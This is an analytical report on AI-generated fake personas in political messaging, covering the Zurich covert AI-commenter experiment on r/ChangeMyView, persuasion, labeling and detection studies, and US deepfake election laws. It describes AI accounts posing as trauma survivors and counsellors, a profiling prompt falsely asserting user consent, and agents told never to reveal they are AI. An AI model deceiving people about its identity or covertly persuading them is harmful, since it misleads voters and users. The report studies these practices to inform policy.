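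Every viewer saw the same Harry and Louise, so anyone who disliked them could criticise an ad that everyone else had seen. AI also makes it affordable for a campaign to invent a different couple for each town or trade, as the Indian campaigners who matched videos to caste and occupation were beginning to do. Few people would then see two versions side by side.

Using generated people in campaign ads avoids misrepresenting real ones. A man who once posed for a stock photograph may end up as a burglar in an attack ad, and the migrants in the Moroccan footage never agreed to represent Mexicans. But it also makes ads harder to check. When a group supporting George H. W. Bush ran its notorious 1988 ad about Willie Horton, a prisoner who committed rape while on a weekend release programme, journalists could examine Horton's record. A campaign can give an invented criminal any race and crime it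 chooses, and journalists have no case to look up.

Campaigns' disclaimers don't handle any of this very well. Twenty seconds into Paxton's ad, a line at the bottom of the screen said, "Certain video content in this ad was generated with artificial intelligence." That was enough for a viewer who had just watched a Senate candidate draw on a Bible in crayon. Under the nurse's video, the same words could refer to the hospital corridor behind her, and a viewer could read them and still believe the nurse was real.

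A more useful notice would state whether the person and the story are real. "This nurse is a fictional character" would work whether an actress or an avatar played her. A campaign that wanted to protect a real nurse could say that an AI-generated presenter was reading her account, and name whoever had checked it.

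## The Reddit experiment and other tests of invented identities

Disclosing that a nurse in a political campaign is fictional matters most if her false life story would otherwise have changed voters' minds. View counts and spending totals can't show whether it would. The best-known experiment in this area put invented people into a Reddit debate forum without telling its users, and the AI-written comments were very persuasive. But the researchers didn't compare commenters who claimed a life story with otherwise identical ones who didn't, so nobody knows how much the invented life stories contributed.

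### AI commenters on r/ChangeMyView

r/ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum with almost four million members. A user posts an opinion, others argue against it, and the user awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind, even partly. The deltas give researchers a public record of which arguments worked.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there through accounts that looked like ordinary users. Their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the process:

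1. Software dropped posts that a model could answer only with knowledge of events after 2023, then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three arms.
2. AI models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post.
3. Another model chose a winner through a knockout tournament.
4. An account posted the winning reply after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content.

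The arms differed in what information the models had. In the Personalization arm, a separate model guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments.

| Arm | What the models had | Comments that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Personalization | The post and the poster's guessed traits | 18.0% | 13–25% |
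| Community Aligned | The post, plus training on past comments that won deltas | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The AI comments won deltas roughly three to six times as often as human ones. The Personalization arm's rate was higher than that of about 99% of users who had commented at least 30 times in the previous year.

These rates call for some caution. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it left out posts that later disappeared from the forum. Someone who deletes a post may have been persuaded, annoyed or embarrassed, so leaving these posts out could have raised or lowered the rates. The human baseline also covers every direct reply, including any written in haste, while each AI comment had been chosen over 15 others. And a delta records what someone was willing to concede that day, which may not last. Even so, the gap is too wide to dismiss,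 because even the weakest arm's interval lies entirely above the human one.

### Survivors, counsellors and a patient

Many of the commenters claimed a specific identity or experience. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that argued against the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man" and another that said it worked at a domestic violence shelter. A third described in some detail being a male survivor of statutory rape at 15. The forum moderators' announcement, recorded in the AI Incident Database as *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), listed others, including a trauma counsellor and a person who had received substandard care in a foreign hospital, a story similar to the invented nurse's but told by a patient.

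The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder, and Reddit let the moderators release an archive of most of them. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used an AI model to label the 1,532 comments in the archive. The model labeled 657 of them (42.9%) as containing a first-person claim to some identity, a broad category that covers a job as well as a trauma. The researchers checked a sample of 100 labels and found no systematic errors.

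About 65% of the AI comments appealed to personal experience and 75% to outside sources such as laws or research, while only 4% cited formal credentials. Earlier studies of the same forum found that most human counter-arguments make no claim to authority.

### How the draft came to be withdrawn

The team told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had finished, and the moderators told the community on 26 April. The forum bans undisclosed AI-generated comments, and the moderators said they would have refused permission. The university's ethics commission had authorised "values based arguments", and the moderators also objected that the team had switched to personalised ones without consulting the commission again.

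The researchers had not asked the posters for consent either. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the instructions for the profiling model nevertheless said users had "provided informed consent", apparently to stop the model from raising privacy concerns.

At first, the university's ethics commission gave the principal investigator only a formal warning. It told the moderators that the risks were "minimal" and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate to the value of the findings. It also said it had no legal power to block publication. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*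 (2025). Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company had banned the accounts and was preparing formal legal demands.

The researchers then decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they apologised and said they had permanently stopped using the data. The university said its ethics committee had given them non-binding advice to justify the approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. The draft was abandoned because of how the team had collected its data. The moderators also doubted the design, partly because the team had mixed several AI models, but nobody has shown that the delta rates are wrong.

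One moderator told Retraction Watch that the experiment had also broken Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation, because the accounts made claims such as "I am a black man". The complaint is fair, but this was not impersonation in the sense that most deepfake laws use, because the account did not pretend to be any particular Black man. The forum's own ban on undisclosed AI clearly covered the experiment. It would not have covered a human volunteer who typed the same false story, although that would also have misled readers about the writer's identity.

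### The missing comparison

The Zurich team varied how the models were trained and what information they received about the poster, but not whether the commenter claimed a life story. The 18% success rate could come from good arguments, quick replies, plentiful citations, the false identities or some mixture of these.

Isolating the effect of the invented identities would require writing two versions of each comment, one with an identity claim, such as being a survivor, and one without, then choosing at random which to post. Comparing the deltas won by the 657 archived comments that claimed an identity with those won by the other 875 wouldn't isolate that effect, because the models chose when to claim one. They may have done so mostly on posts where a personal story fits, and people may change their minds more or less easily on those topics. The archive also doesn't record which arm of the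 experiment each comment came from.

A survey experiment about labels comes closest to supplying the missing arm. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and named no author to the rest. The human expert was invented, but 89% of the readers in that group believed the label.

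The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Readers who thought an AI had written the message moved 1.04 points less than those who thought a human expert had written it. The 95% interval ran from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more, so the invented expert may have made no difference.

That result probably doesn't carry over to the nurse. Readers can weigh a policy expert's evidence for themselves, so it makes little difference who presents it, but they have only the nurse's word for what happened on her ward. Gallegos and colleagues themselves expected readers to judge AI more harshly if it wrote personal, human-sounding appeals.

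*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports much larger tests. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models that tried to persuade them. The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Simply telling the model to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.34 points. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points (95% interval 1.84 to 2.75), and the next most effective strategy added 1.37 (0.92 to 1.81). Storytelling was one of the eight, so it can't have added more than 1.37 points.

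The design did not vary who the speaker claimed to be, and telling a story is different from claiming to have lived it. In a side test, the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, and it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive (a difference of −0.73 points, p = 0.157). That test involved falsehoods about the issue, not falsehoods about the speaker like the nurse's.

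### Fitting the message to the reader

Tailoring arguments to a person's traits has produced only small gains in persuasion. In the Zurich experiment, knowing the poster's traits raised the success rate from 16.8% to 18.0%, and the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect far more precisely. Their three methods ranged from putting a person's stated views in the model's instructions to training the model on nine further pieces of demographic and political information. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) to the 8.5 points that untailored conversation achieved, a real gain but only about a twentieth as large.

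Other studies disagree about whether tailoring works at all, according to *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026). That paper tested donation appeals and found that a message tailored to the wrong kind of reader did worse than a generic one. An operator who guesses people's traits from their posts, as the Zurich team did, will sometimes guess wrong and do worse than if they had not tailored the message.

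These experiments tested tailoring the argument. An operator with a video generator can also tailor the speaker, by showing farmers a farmer and nurses a nurse. The Indian campaigners who matched videos to caste and occupation were beginning to do this, and some of the people running pro-Trump avatars may have been as well. A speaker who resembles the audience might well persuade people more than a tailored argument does, but the experiments didn't test this.

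### What an AI label changes

Gallegos and colleagues tested the effect of labels. The comparison that matters for policy is between readers who saw an AI label and readers who saw no author, and the difference was 0.11 points, with an interval from −1.73 to 1.96. A label might therefore reduce an effect of nearly ten points by two at most. Older readers were a partial exception, responding less to a message labelled as AI than to one credited to a human expert (−3.13 points, −5.80 to −0.46).

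Two later reports reach similar conclusions. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a study of 955 people who held a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts would reject. GPT-4o argued against the belief over two rounds of conversation, and weakened it whether or not people recognised GPT-4o as AI. Walsh (2025) suggests that people may even find some arguments more credible from an AI than from a human they would have ignored, in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, a report on research at Stanford's business school.

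Labels are still useful. Nearly 95% of the readers who saw the AI label believed it, so they knew who had written the message. They then found the argument convincing, as they were entitled to. People who watched the invented nurse have a complaint even if their vote stays the same, because they were wrong about who was talking to them, and an accurate label would correct that mistake.

The study's label also credited "an expert AI model", which is more flattering than the plain tags that platforms such as TikTok require. The researchers chose topics on which few people hold firm views, to make persuasion easier and give any effect of the label the best chance of showing up. They revealed the true author only after taking their measurements, so the study doesn't show how people react on learning that a speaker they believed in was fictional, the situation in which a label ought to matter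 most.

### Whether people notice

Readers are poor at recognising AI text without help. Among participants in the label study who were not told who wrote the message, 39% thought it was a human, 31% thought it was an AI, and the rest were unsure. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, cites another study, of election disinformation written by 13 models, in which human judges correctly distinguished AI text from human text only 42% of the time.

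The Zurich draft reports that forum users "never raised concerns" that AI had written the comments. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because users apparently did not normally feel free to accuse one another of being bots. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to explain that discussing the fake accounts would not break the forum's Rule 3. Reddit had also already removed some of the accounts for violating its terms of service, and only 13 of the 34 were still active when the moderators published their list. The specific reason for the removals isn't public, and Reddit may have detected automation rather than AI writing, but the accounts did not blend in as smoothly as the draft implies.

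Argument style may not reveal an AI either. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) placed AI agents in online discussions and instructed them to behave as human participants and never hint at being artificial. Some agents were supportive and others contrarian, to test whether people would recognise only one type. The paper concludes, as its title indicates, that the way someone talks no longer shows whether they are a human or an AI.

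All of these tests used text. A face or a video gives people more to check, such as Jessica Foster's jumbled insignia, but it may also win trust that text would not. Results for text can't show which effect is stronger. The comments under the videos can't either, because someone who suspects a fake can scroll on without commenting.

Software might detect invented personas better by tracking how an account behaves over time. Olejnik had four small AI models that can run on ordinary computers play eight political personas across 180 r/ChangeMyView threads. The models produced 11,520 replies and never refused. One of the four then scored how well each reply, including its own, matched the persona's style, tone and politics, and the typical score was a little over 4 out of 5. Olejnik proposes using this consistency to detect such accounts, since an account that keeps exactly the same voice on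 every subject may be a machine. Investigators could also ask a suspect account about its biography in several threads and look for contradictions.

Checking whether an account is too consistent is a sensible test, but it is untried on real accounts. The study also had no human partisans for comparison, and many real people say the same thing in the same tone about everything. The test would have missed some crude fakes, such as the pro-Trump avatar whose hair and eyes changed colour, because they were inconsistent. An operator who learned of the test could also tell the model to be inconsistent occasionally.

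### One conversation and the impression of a crowd

Most of these results come from studies in which people agreed to read a single message or have a single conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the change produced by a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. But they doubted that people would sit through long political discussions with an AI outside a survey.

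A field experiment from November 2026 supports that doubt. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), people used a chat assistant called OurAI, which covertly argued one side of the debate on universal basic income to some of them. Their views hardly changed. One likely reason is that basic income seldom came up. Even when a conversation offered an opening, the assistant mentioned it only 11% of the time. The assistant hid its purpose but did not pretend to be a person, so the study doesn't show what eight weeks of friendship with an invented woman would do.

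Forty invented nurses could also lead voters to believe that nurses everywhere had turned against the candidate, even if none of them changed anybody's mind about the candidate. That belief about other people can, for instance, make someone keep quiet or stay at home even if their own view stays the same.

The Zurich experiment could not detect this. The archive's 1,532 comments were spread across 1,515 threads, so a poster almost always encountered only one AI commenter. The label and tailoring studies measured each person's own opinion, and none of the results described above includes an estimate of how many others agree.

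*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) comes nearest to testing whether apparent agreement among invented personas sways people. Some participants heard an AI agent make its case alongside a second agent, which played another listener. When the second agent appeared to be persuaded, participants tended to be persuaded too. This is conformity with one fellow listener in a shared conversation, which is very different from scrolling past forty strangers who seem to have reached the same opinion independently.

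Researchers could directly test whether invented personas change people's sense of what a group believes. They could show people the same argument from one apparent nurse or from forty, then ask what share of nurses they think agree. They could then reveal that one person ran all forty accounts and ask again, to see whether the impression persists.

Even that would miss people who never saw the posts. Writing about Africa, where many people are offline, Schroeder and colleagues point out that journalists, election monitors and officials may treat social media as a guide to public opinion. A reporter who mistakes forty accounts for a trend can pass that impression on to readers and radio listeners, who can't inspect the accounts themselves.

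## US election deepfake laws and the requirement of a real person

More than thirty US states have passed laws on AI-made election media, mainly to stop fake videos of candidates. Federal law has no general rule on AI in political ads.

### The federal gap

Members of Congress have introduced bills on AI in elections but have not passed a general rule. *The Federal and State Legislative Landscape on the Use of AI* (Kuckuk, 2025) describes a bill from the 2023–24 session that would have banned distributing materially deceptive AI-generated media, particularly political ads. In June 2026 federal law still did not regulate such ads, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley.

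The closest thing to a rule is a provision against fraudulently misrepresenting campaign authority, which means falsely claiming to speak for a candidate or party. The Federal Election Commission's *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024) describes its two parts:

1. A federal candidate, or someone working for one, may not pose as speaking or acting for another candidate or party on a matter that damages them.
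2. Nobody may pose as speaking or acting for a candidate or party in order to collect contributions.

The Commission takes "damaging" to mean that the message is intended to suppress votes for the candidate or party whose name the speaker misused.

In July 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Commission to write a rule applying the first part to deliberately deceptive AI-made content, unless the content carried a clear disclosure. The Commission received more than 2,000 comments but declined in September 2024 because the provision is "technology neutral" and already covers AI, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024). It instead issued nonbinding guidance to that effect. Discussion at the meeting suggested that most commissioners thought they lacked the authority to do more, according to the Congressional Research Service's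 *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy*. Public Citizen had itself acknowledged the provision's "narrow reach."

The invented nurse falls outside both parts because she claims to speak only for herself. If a rival candidate's staff had instead made her wear the candidate's campaign badge and tell supporters to stay at home, the first part would probably apply. That part depends on a false claim of authority, so it shouldn't matter that the campaign has no such employee. If she asked for donations to the campaign, the second part could apply to whoever made her.

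The cloned candidate, however, is not always covered. Neither part would apply if an independent group or an anonymous stranger made the clone and did not ask for money.

Even a clear violation would have been hard to punish before the midterms. By October 2026 the Commission had only two members left (CBS News, *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the*, 2026). It needs four to write rules or enforce the law, though the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

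Other federal rules apply to particular methods of delivery. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received robocalls that used a clone of President Biden's voice to urge them not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission used its existing rules against faked caller ID to impose a $6 million fine. Those rules would not apply to a video on TikTok.

### Bans, disclaimers and private suits

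California and Texas passed the first state laws on election deepfakes in 2019, and most of the others date from 2024 or later. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with such laws in June 2026, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). A paper by Feilian Huang and Yujia Liu puts the number at 33 by September, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Huang & Liu on the First AI-Saturated Election* (2026).

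Disclaimer laws are by far the most common type, found in 28 of the 31 states in the June count. These laws let a campaign run a deepfake as long as it tells viewers how it made the video. Louisiana's law of June 2026, for example, requires a warning on certain ads that falsely depict candidates. Omitting the warning can bring a fine of up to $2,000, two years in prison or both, if the ad damages the candidate's reputation or deceives voters. A separate Louisiana law covers calls that reproduce a public figure's voice.

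Maryland, Minnesota and Texas ban certain election deepfakes even when they carry a warning. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also lists Oregon, so it is not entirely settled which states have this kind of ban and which allow deepfakes that carry a warning.

Both types of law can allow private suits. In most states, a candidate shown in a deepfake can sue whoever paid for the ad and seek its removal, according to the Wiley guide. Some states also give everyone a property-like right in their own face and voice, enforceable much like a copyright. In Maryland, only the state can enforce the deepfake law. California once let almost anyone who received a deceptive ad sue over it, but a federal judge struck down that law on free-speech grounds in 2025, and the state has appealed.

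Nobody holds a property right in the invented nurse's face, so the result in her case depends on how the other laws define the media they cover.

### Candidates, individuals and false events

Arizona's definition is among the narrowest. The statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Arizona Revised Statutes Title 16. Elections and Electors § 16-1024*, prohibits knowingly creating and distributing an unlabelled "deceptive and fraudulent deepfake of that candidate who is on that ballot" within 90 days of an election. A fake of the candidate's spouse would therefore fall outside it. The statute also applies only if the maker intends to convince a reasonable person that "a real individual" said or did something they did not.

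A law that covers only candidates can leave out even a sitting president. New Hampshire prosecuted the consultant behind the Biden robocalls under older state laws against voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him in June 2025 after his lawyers argued that Biden was not a declared candidate on the ballot (Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026, *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*). Defendants could raise the same defence under Arizona's wording.

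California's AB 2839, the law that the judge struck down, protected a longer list of people and things. It covered a candidate falsely "portrayed as doing or saying something" if this was likely to hurt the candidate's reputation or electoral chances. It also covered officials in some circumstances, and any voting machine, ballot or polling place "portrayed in a materially false way", according to the California Assembly Elections Committee. A deepfake of an invented poll worker shredding ballots would probably have broken this law because of how it portrayed the ballots, even though the worker did not exist.

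Minnesota's law protects any individual, famous or not. The Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* defines a deepfake as media so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it shows the "speech or conduct of an individual who did not in fact engage" in it. Its production must also depend substantially on technical means, so the law does not cover an actor who does a good impression of the governor.

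Texas's deepfake statute, quoted in the National Law Review, covers a deliberately deceptive video that "appears to depict a real person" doing something that never happened. The law covers only video and only state-level races, according to Digital Watch's *Deepfakes in campaign ads expose limits of Texas election law*. It did not apply to Ken Paxton's ad showing James Talarico rewriting Genesis, because they were running for the US Senate.

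Maryland's wording is harder to classify. As printed in the Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 141*, the law refers to "a realistic but false depiction of a person" that an ordinary viewer would take for an actual recording "of the person depicted". The passage does not use the word "real", but its reference to an actual recording suggests that the person must exist.

New York is different because its definition does not require the media to depict a real person. Under the New York State Senate's *Political communication*, a political message needs a disclosure if it includes realistic, computer-made media that "depicts a scenario that did not actually occur". The media must be "visually or audibly indistinguishable from reality" to a reasonable person, so realistic audio alone can meet this part of the test. City & State (2026) reported that in May 2026 Blakeman, the Republican candidate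 for governor, posted an AI video in the style of South Park in which Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani seemed to say things they had never said. The animation was clearly not real footage, but the voices sounded real. The law exempts satire.

### The invented nurse, element by element

Suppose the nurse's video appears without an AI notice two weeks before an election for governor. Her operator knows she is invented and wants the candidate to lose.

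The persona's video easily meets the test of deception in all five states, because a reasonable viewer would think it was a genuine recording and the operator made it to give that impression.

The intent requirements are also easy to meet. Minnesota and Texas require intent to injure a candidate or influence the result, and Arizona requires intent to injure the candidate's reputation. The fake nurse's accusation about a closed hospital fits all three. California required malice, which a prosecutor or plaintiff could probably show from the operator's knowledge that the nurse was fake. New York requires only actual knowledge that the media is deceptive.

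The laws' time windows cover a post made two weeks before the vote, but they could miss much of a slower campaign. Texas covers the last 30 days, Arizona the last 90 and AB 2839 the last 120. Minnesota covers the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and then the period after absentee voting begins. New York's disclosure duty has no time window. Jessica Foster's operator built a following over four months. An operator who spent a year building the nurse's following could do most of that work before the windows in the other states opened, and voters would already trust her when she first mentioned the hospital.

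The Arizona and California laws don't cover the nurse's video, because neither she nor anything else in it is a fake of a candidate. A prosecutor might have a stronger case in Texas and Minnesota. Taken literally, the Texas wording covers a video that *appears* to show a real person, and the nurse's video does, since viewers would not trust her otherwise. But Powers Gardner and Cleland read the Texas law as covering only fakes that depict a real person, and a court would probably agree, because judges tend to resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

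Minnesota's wording allows a similar argument. The nurse is "an individual who did not in fact engage" in the speech, but only in the thin sense that she does not exist and so has never engaged in anything. Officials do not seem to read the law this way. The Minnesota Secretary of State's *Minnesota Law Regulating Election-Related Deep Fakes 2024* (2024) describes deepfakes as media that "realistically impersonate someone" without their consent or knowledge.

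The consent requirement makes the literal reading even less plausible. Minnesota's statute applies only if the operator acted without the consent of the "depicted individual". Nobody consented on the invented nurse's behalf, so a prosecutor could argue that this element is met. But a consent requirement assumes that somebody exists who can consent. If the statute covered invented people, a campaign could never legally use one near an election, even with a label, but could use a fake of a real nurse who had agreed to it, which the legislature is unlikely to have wanted.

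The invented nurse meets every element of New York's statute, so the operator must add a notice. The prescribed wording is "This video has been manipulated", which could lead viewers to think that somebody had edited genuine footage of a real nurse.

Enforcement is also a problem. Under the statute, a "candidate whose voice or likeness appears" in the media has a private right to sue. The accused candidate does not appear in the nurse's video, and the nurse cannot sue, so the duty applies but the people who would normally enforce it cannot.

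### Changing one fact at a time

The table shows how small changes would probably affect the result. The answers are based on the statutes' wording, not court decisions. "Yes" means that an unlabelled video would break the law as enacted. This includes California's law, which the state can no longer enforce.

| Unlabelled video | Arizona | Minnesota | Texas | New York | California AB 2839 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
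| Candidate shown confessing in a cloned voice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invented nurse | No | Probably not | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Nurse who looks like a particular real nurse | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Invented nurse beside a fake of the candidate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invented nurse who describes a meeting that never happened | No | Probably not | Probably not | Yes | Possibly |

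If the nurse closely resembles a real woman who works at the hospital, viewers who know that woman will think she made the accusation, and the video meets the Minnesota and Texas requirement of a real individual. In Minnesota, the real nurse could ask a court to stop the video. So could the candidate, because the statute also lets a candidate who is "injured or likely to be injured" sue. The false accusation harms him no more than it would if the nurse resembled no one, but he has a remedy because she resembles a real woman.

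The election deepfake laws in Arizona and California still would not apply, because the real nurse is not a candidate. She would have to rely on general laws about likeness or defamation.

The resemblance might also be accidental, since a generator that produces thousands of middle-aged women in scrubs will sometimes produce one who looks like a specific real person. Minnesota's law applies only if the person who spreads the video knows it is a deepfake or is reckless about whether it is. That wording is hard to apply to an operator who knows the video is synthetic but doesn't know that the nurse resembles anyone.

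If the original invented nurse appears beside the candidate and begs him to save the ward, and an AI-made version of him laughs, all five laws apply. In New York, the candidate can also sue because his likeness appears. The laugh triggers the laws, so the result would be the same if the nurse were a real actress or did not appear at all.

If the fake picture instead shows the candidate hugging the nurse, Arizona's law probably doesn't apply, because the maker doesn't intend to injure the candidate's reputation. For the same reason, it would not cover the picture of Trump giving Jessica Foster roses, even if he had been on the ballot. Minnesota's law could still cover the hug if the maker wanted to influence the election and the candidate had not agreed to the picture.

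In the last version the nurse is alone on screen again, but she says the candidate told her in private that her patients weren't worth the money. No such meeting took place. This is arguably worse for the candidate than the laugh, since a private remark is harder to disprove. Arizona's law covers false recordings of a candidate's appearance, speech or conduct, but the nurse's video contains only her account of what the candidate said. The Minnesota and Texas laws probably wouldn't cover it either.

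California's AB 2839 used the looser word "portrayed". Someone can portray a man as cruel just by telling a story about him, so the law might have covered the nurse's story. If the operator also generated a ten-second clip of the meeting, the laws of all five states would clearly apply.

The candidate could also sue for defamation over the invented meeting, as he could if a real nurse had told the same lie. The story would be easier to prove false because the nurse does not exist, but he would still have to find the persona's operator.

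The frightened nurse who tells her own story through a generated face has copied nobody, so the same narrow definitions leave her as free in Arizona as the operator of the invented nurse. In New York, if her video counted as a political communication, she would probably have to tell viewers that it had been "manipulated", which would make them doubt a true account.

### Why legislators protected real people

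The limits of these laws mostly follow from the harm legislators had in mind. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of a companion to AB 2839 describes the danger as voters wrongly thinking that "a candidate said or did something", and a bill drafted against that danger will naturally refer to a candidate in its definition. Legislators don't seem to have considered invented people and decided to leave them out.

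Minnesota's requirement of a real person came partly from laws on sexual images. The 2023 act that created the state's election deepfake offence also dealt with sexual deepfakes, and it closely resembled existing "revenge porn" laws, according to FOX 9's *‘Deep fakes’ law will make image-altering distribution illegal without consent in Minnesota*. The consent of the person shown is central to a law about intimate images. The election offence also depends on whether that person consented, although the voters it protects are not the people shown.

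Deepfakes of real candidates are also easier to legislate against than invented personas. DU-CAID, a University of Denver project that tracks AI legislation, counts roughly 130 bills on AI-made political content and calls a candidate's fabricated words a well-defined harm with "clear victims". It lists candidates, voters and the democratic process as victims, but the candidate is the one who can quickly go to court with proof of what he or she really said.

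Advocates also supplied ready-made wording. Public Citizen's *Model State Law on Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes in Election Communications* covers media that "depicts a candidate or political party", and Arizona's statute is close to it. The model's second test is whether the media gives a "fundamentally different understanding" from the unaltered original, which can't be applied to the nurse because there is no original of her.

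Supporters also defended the narrowness as a way to protect speech. Common Cause, a group that campaigns for open government, described AB 2839 as "narrowly tailored" and stressed that it did not restrict obviously fake or satirical content. The court still struck it down, which gives legislators little reason to widen their definitions. In *Prohibiting AI Election Interference*, Balderree (2026), a Utah state senator, outlined a proposal that again depends on the consent of "a depicted individual".

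### Bills that would have covered invented people

New York legislators considered two bills on deepfakes in early 2024. LegiScan's *NY S08631* was limited to "a candidate's appearance, speech, or conduct", while LegiScan's *NY S08400* covered media "either manipulated or entirely artificial" that showed a scenario that did not occur. Both failed, but the state budget enacted that April adopted the wording about a false scenario, which is why the nurse needs a label in New York.

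The New York State Assembly bill *A. 10715* (2026) would have moved from requiring a label on such media to banning it during the election season if the publisher lacked written consent from "any depicted individual" and meant to influence the result. The nurse example raises the same puzzle here as in Minnesota. The bill failed in June 2026, according to Public Citizen's *Tracker*.

The clearest attempt to drop the real-person requirement was the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 556*, introduced in November 2024 by Representative González. It would have replaced the words about appearing to depict a real person with "artificially generated media", meaning images, audio, video or written text made with generative AI "or other computer software with the intent to deceive". It would have kept the 30-day window and the requirement that the maker intend to injure a candidate or influence the election.

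The invented nurse would have broken this law, and so would a column by Ervin B. Hoskins, the invented American journalist, if the operators had aimed it at a Texas election. But "other computer software" includes a word processor, so a candidate who typed a misleading leaflet might also have committed a crime. The frightened nurse would have been at risk too, since she wants viewers to accept a face that is not hers and presumably hopes to affect the vote. Whatever González intended, the bill deleted a phrase that had greatly narrowed the law and added very little to limit it instead.

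H.B. 556 failed in June 2025. A narrower bill passed the Texas House before it also failed. It covered only an officeholder's or candidate's appearance, speech or conduct, according to the Texas Legislature. Representative Talarico's bill from the same session, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2795*, would have added altered still images and removed the 30-day limit, but it kept "real person" in the definition of a deepfake video.

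Few commentators besides Painter have taken up invented people directly. Powers Gardner and Cleland argue that, as a rule, using AI should not change whether conduct is lawful. They do not discuss invented people, but a state that followed this principle would treat the invented nurse exactly like an actress in scrubs who gives a false name. It could still punish whoever hid the payment for either video, because concealing who paid for a political message is on their short list of conduct worth banning.

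## US rules that cover people who do not exist, and the First Amendment

Some American rules apply to the invented nurse just as they do to a clone of the candidate, because they depend on how a message was made, how it was delivered or what it advertised. A few cover politics, but the strictest cover only commerce, largely because the First Amendment protects political speech more strongly than advertising.

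### Disclaimers on AI-made political ads

Michigan, Wisconsin and California require an AI-use disclaimer on some political ads, whether or not the people in them are real. Florida has a similar law, but it covers only ads that depict a real person.

| State | Ads covered | Notice | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Paid ads on a candidate, election or ballot question with pictures, sound or video made wholly or substantially with AI | On screen and spoken | Fine of up to $250, then up to $1,000 for each later violation |
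| Wisconsin | Political committees' audio and video ads with AI-made content | On screen throughout the AI-made part, or spoken at the start and end of an audio ad | Up to $1,000 for each intentional violation |
| California | Political committees' ads with realistic media made entirely with AI, or real media that AI has materially altered | On screen or spoken | Court order or civil and administrative remedies, but no criminal charge |
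| Florida | Political ads in which AI-made content appears to show a real person doing something that did not happen, with intent to injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue | On screen or spoken | Criminal misdemeanour, plus civil penalties |

A campaign that paid for an ad with the invented nurse would need a notice in the first three states, but probably not in Florida. The Florida Senate's *Use of artificial intelligence* (2024) contains the same phrase as the Texas deepfake law, "appears to depict a real person", and a court would probably read it just as narrowly.

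Wisconsin's notice is the most useful to a viewer because its wording depends on whether AI made the pictures, the sound or both, under the Wisconsin Legislature's *2023 Wisconsin Act 123* (2024). The Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Campaign Finance Act* requires only four seconds of text in a video, though a voice must also read the notice aloud. California's test, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2355 (2024), Section 8*, is whether fully AI-made media "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be authentic". The nurse fits that test well, and most cartoons do not. A viewer would not learn from any of these notices that the nurse does not exist.

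Michigan's rule took effect in February 2024 and has led to one complaint, officials told Bridge Michigan. The complaint was about an ad that seemed to put footage of Bridget Brink, a Democratic candidate for Congress, onto a folder on Trump's desk. The group behind the ad denied using AI. The state does not apply the rule to federal candidates, because the wider campaign finance act excludes them from its definition of a candidate. Elias Law Group had warned that federal campaign law might override the rule in those races.

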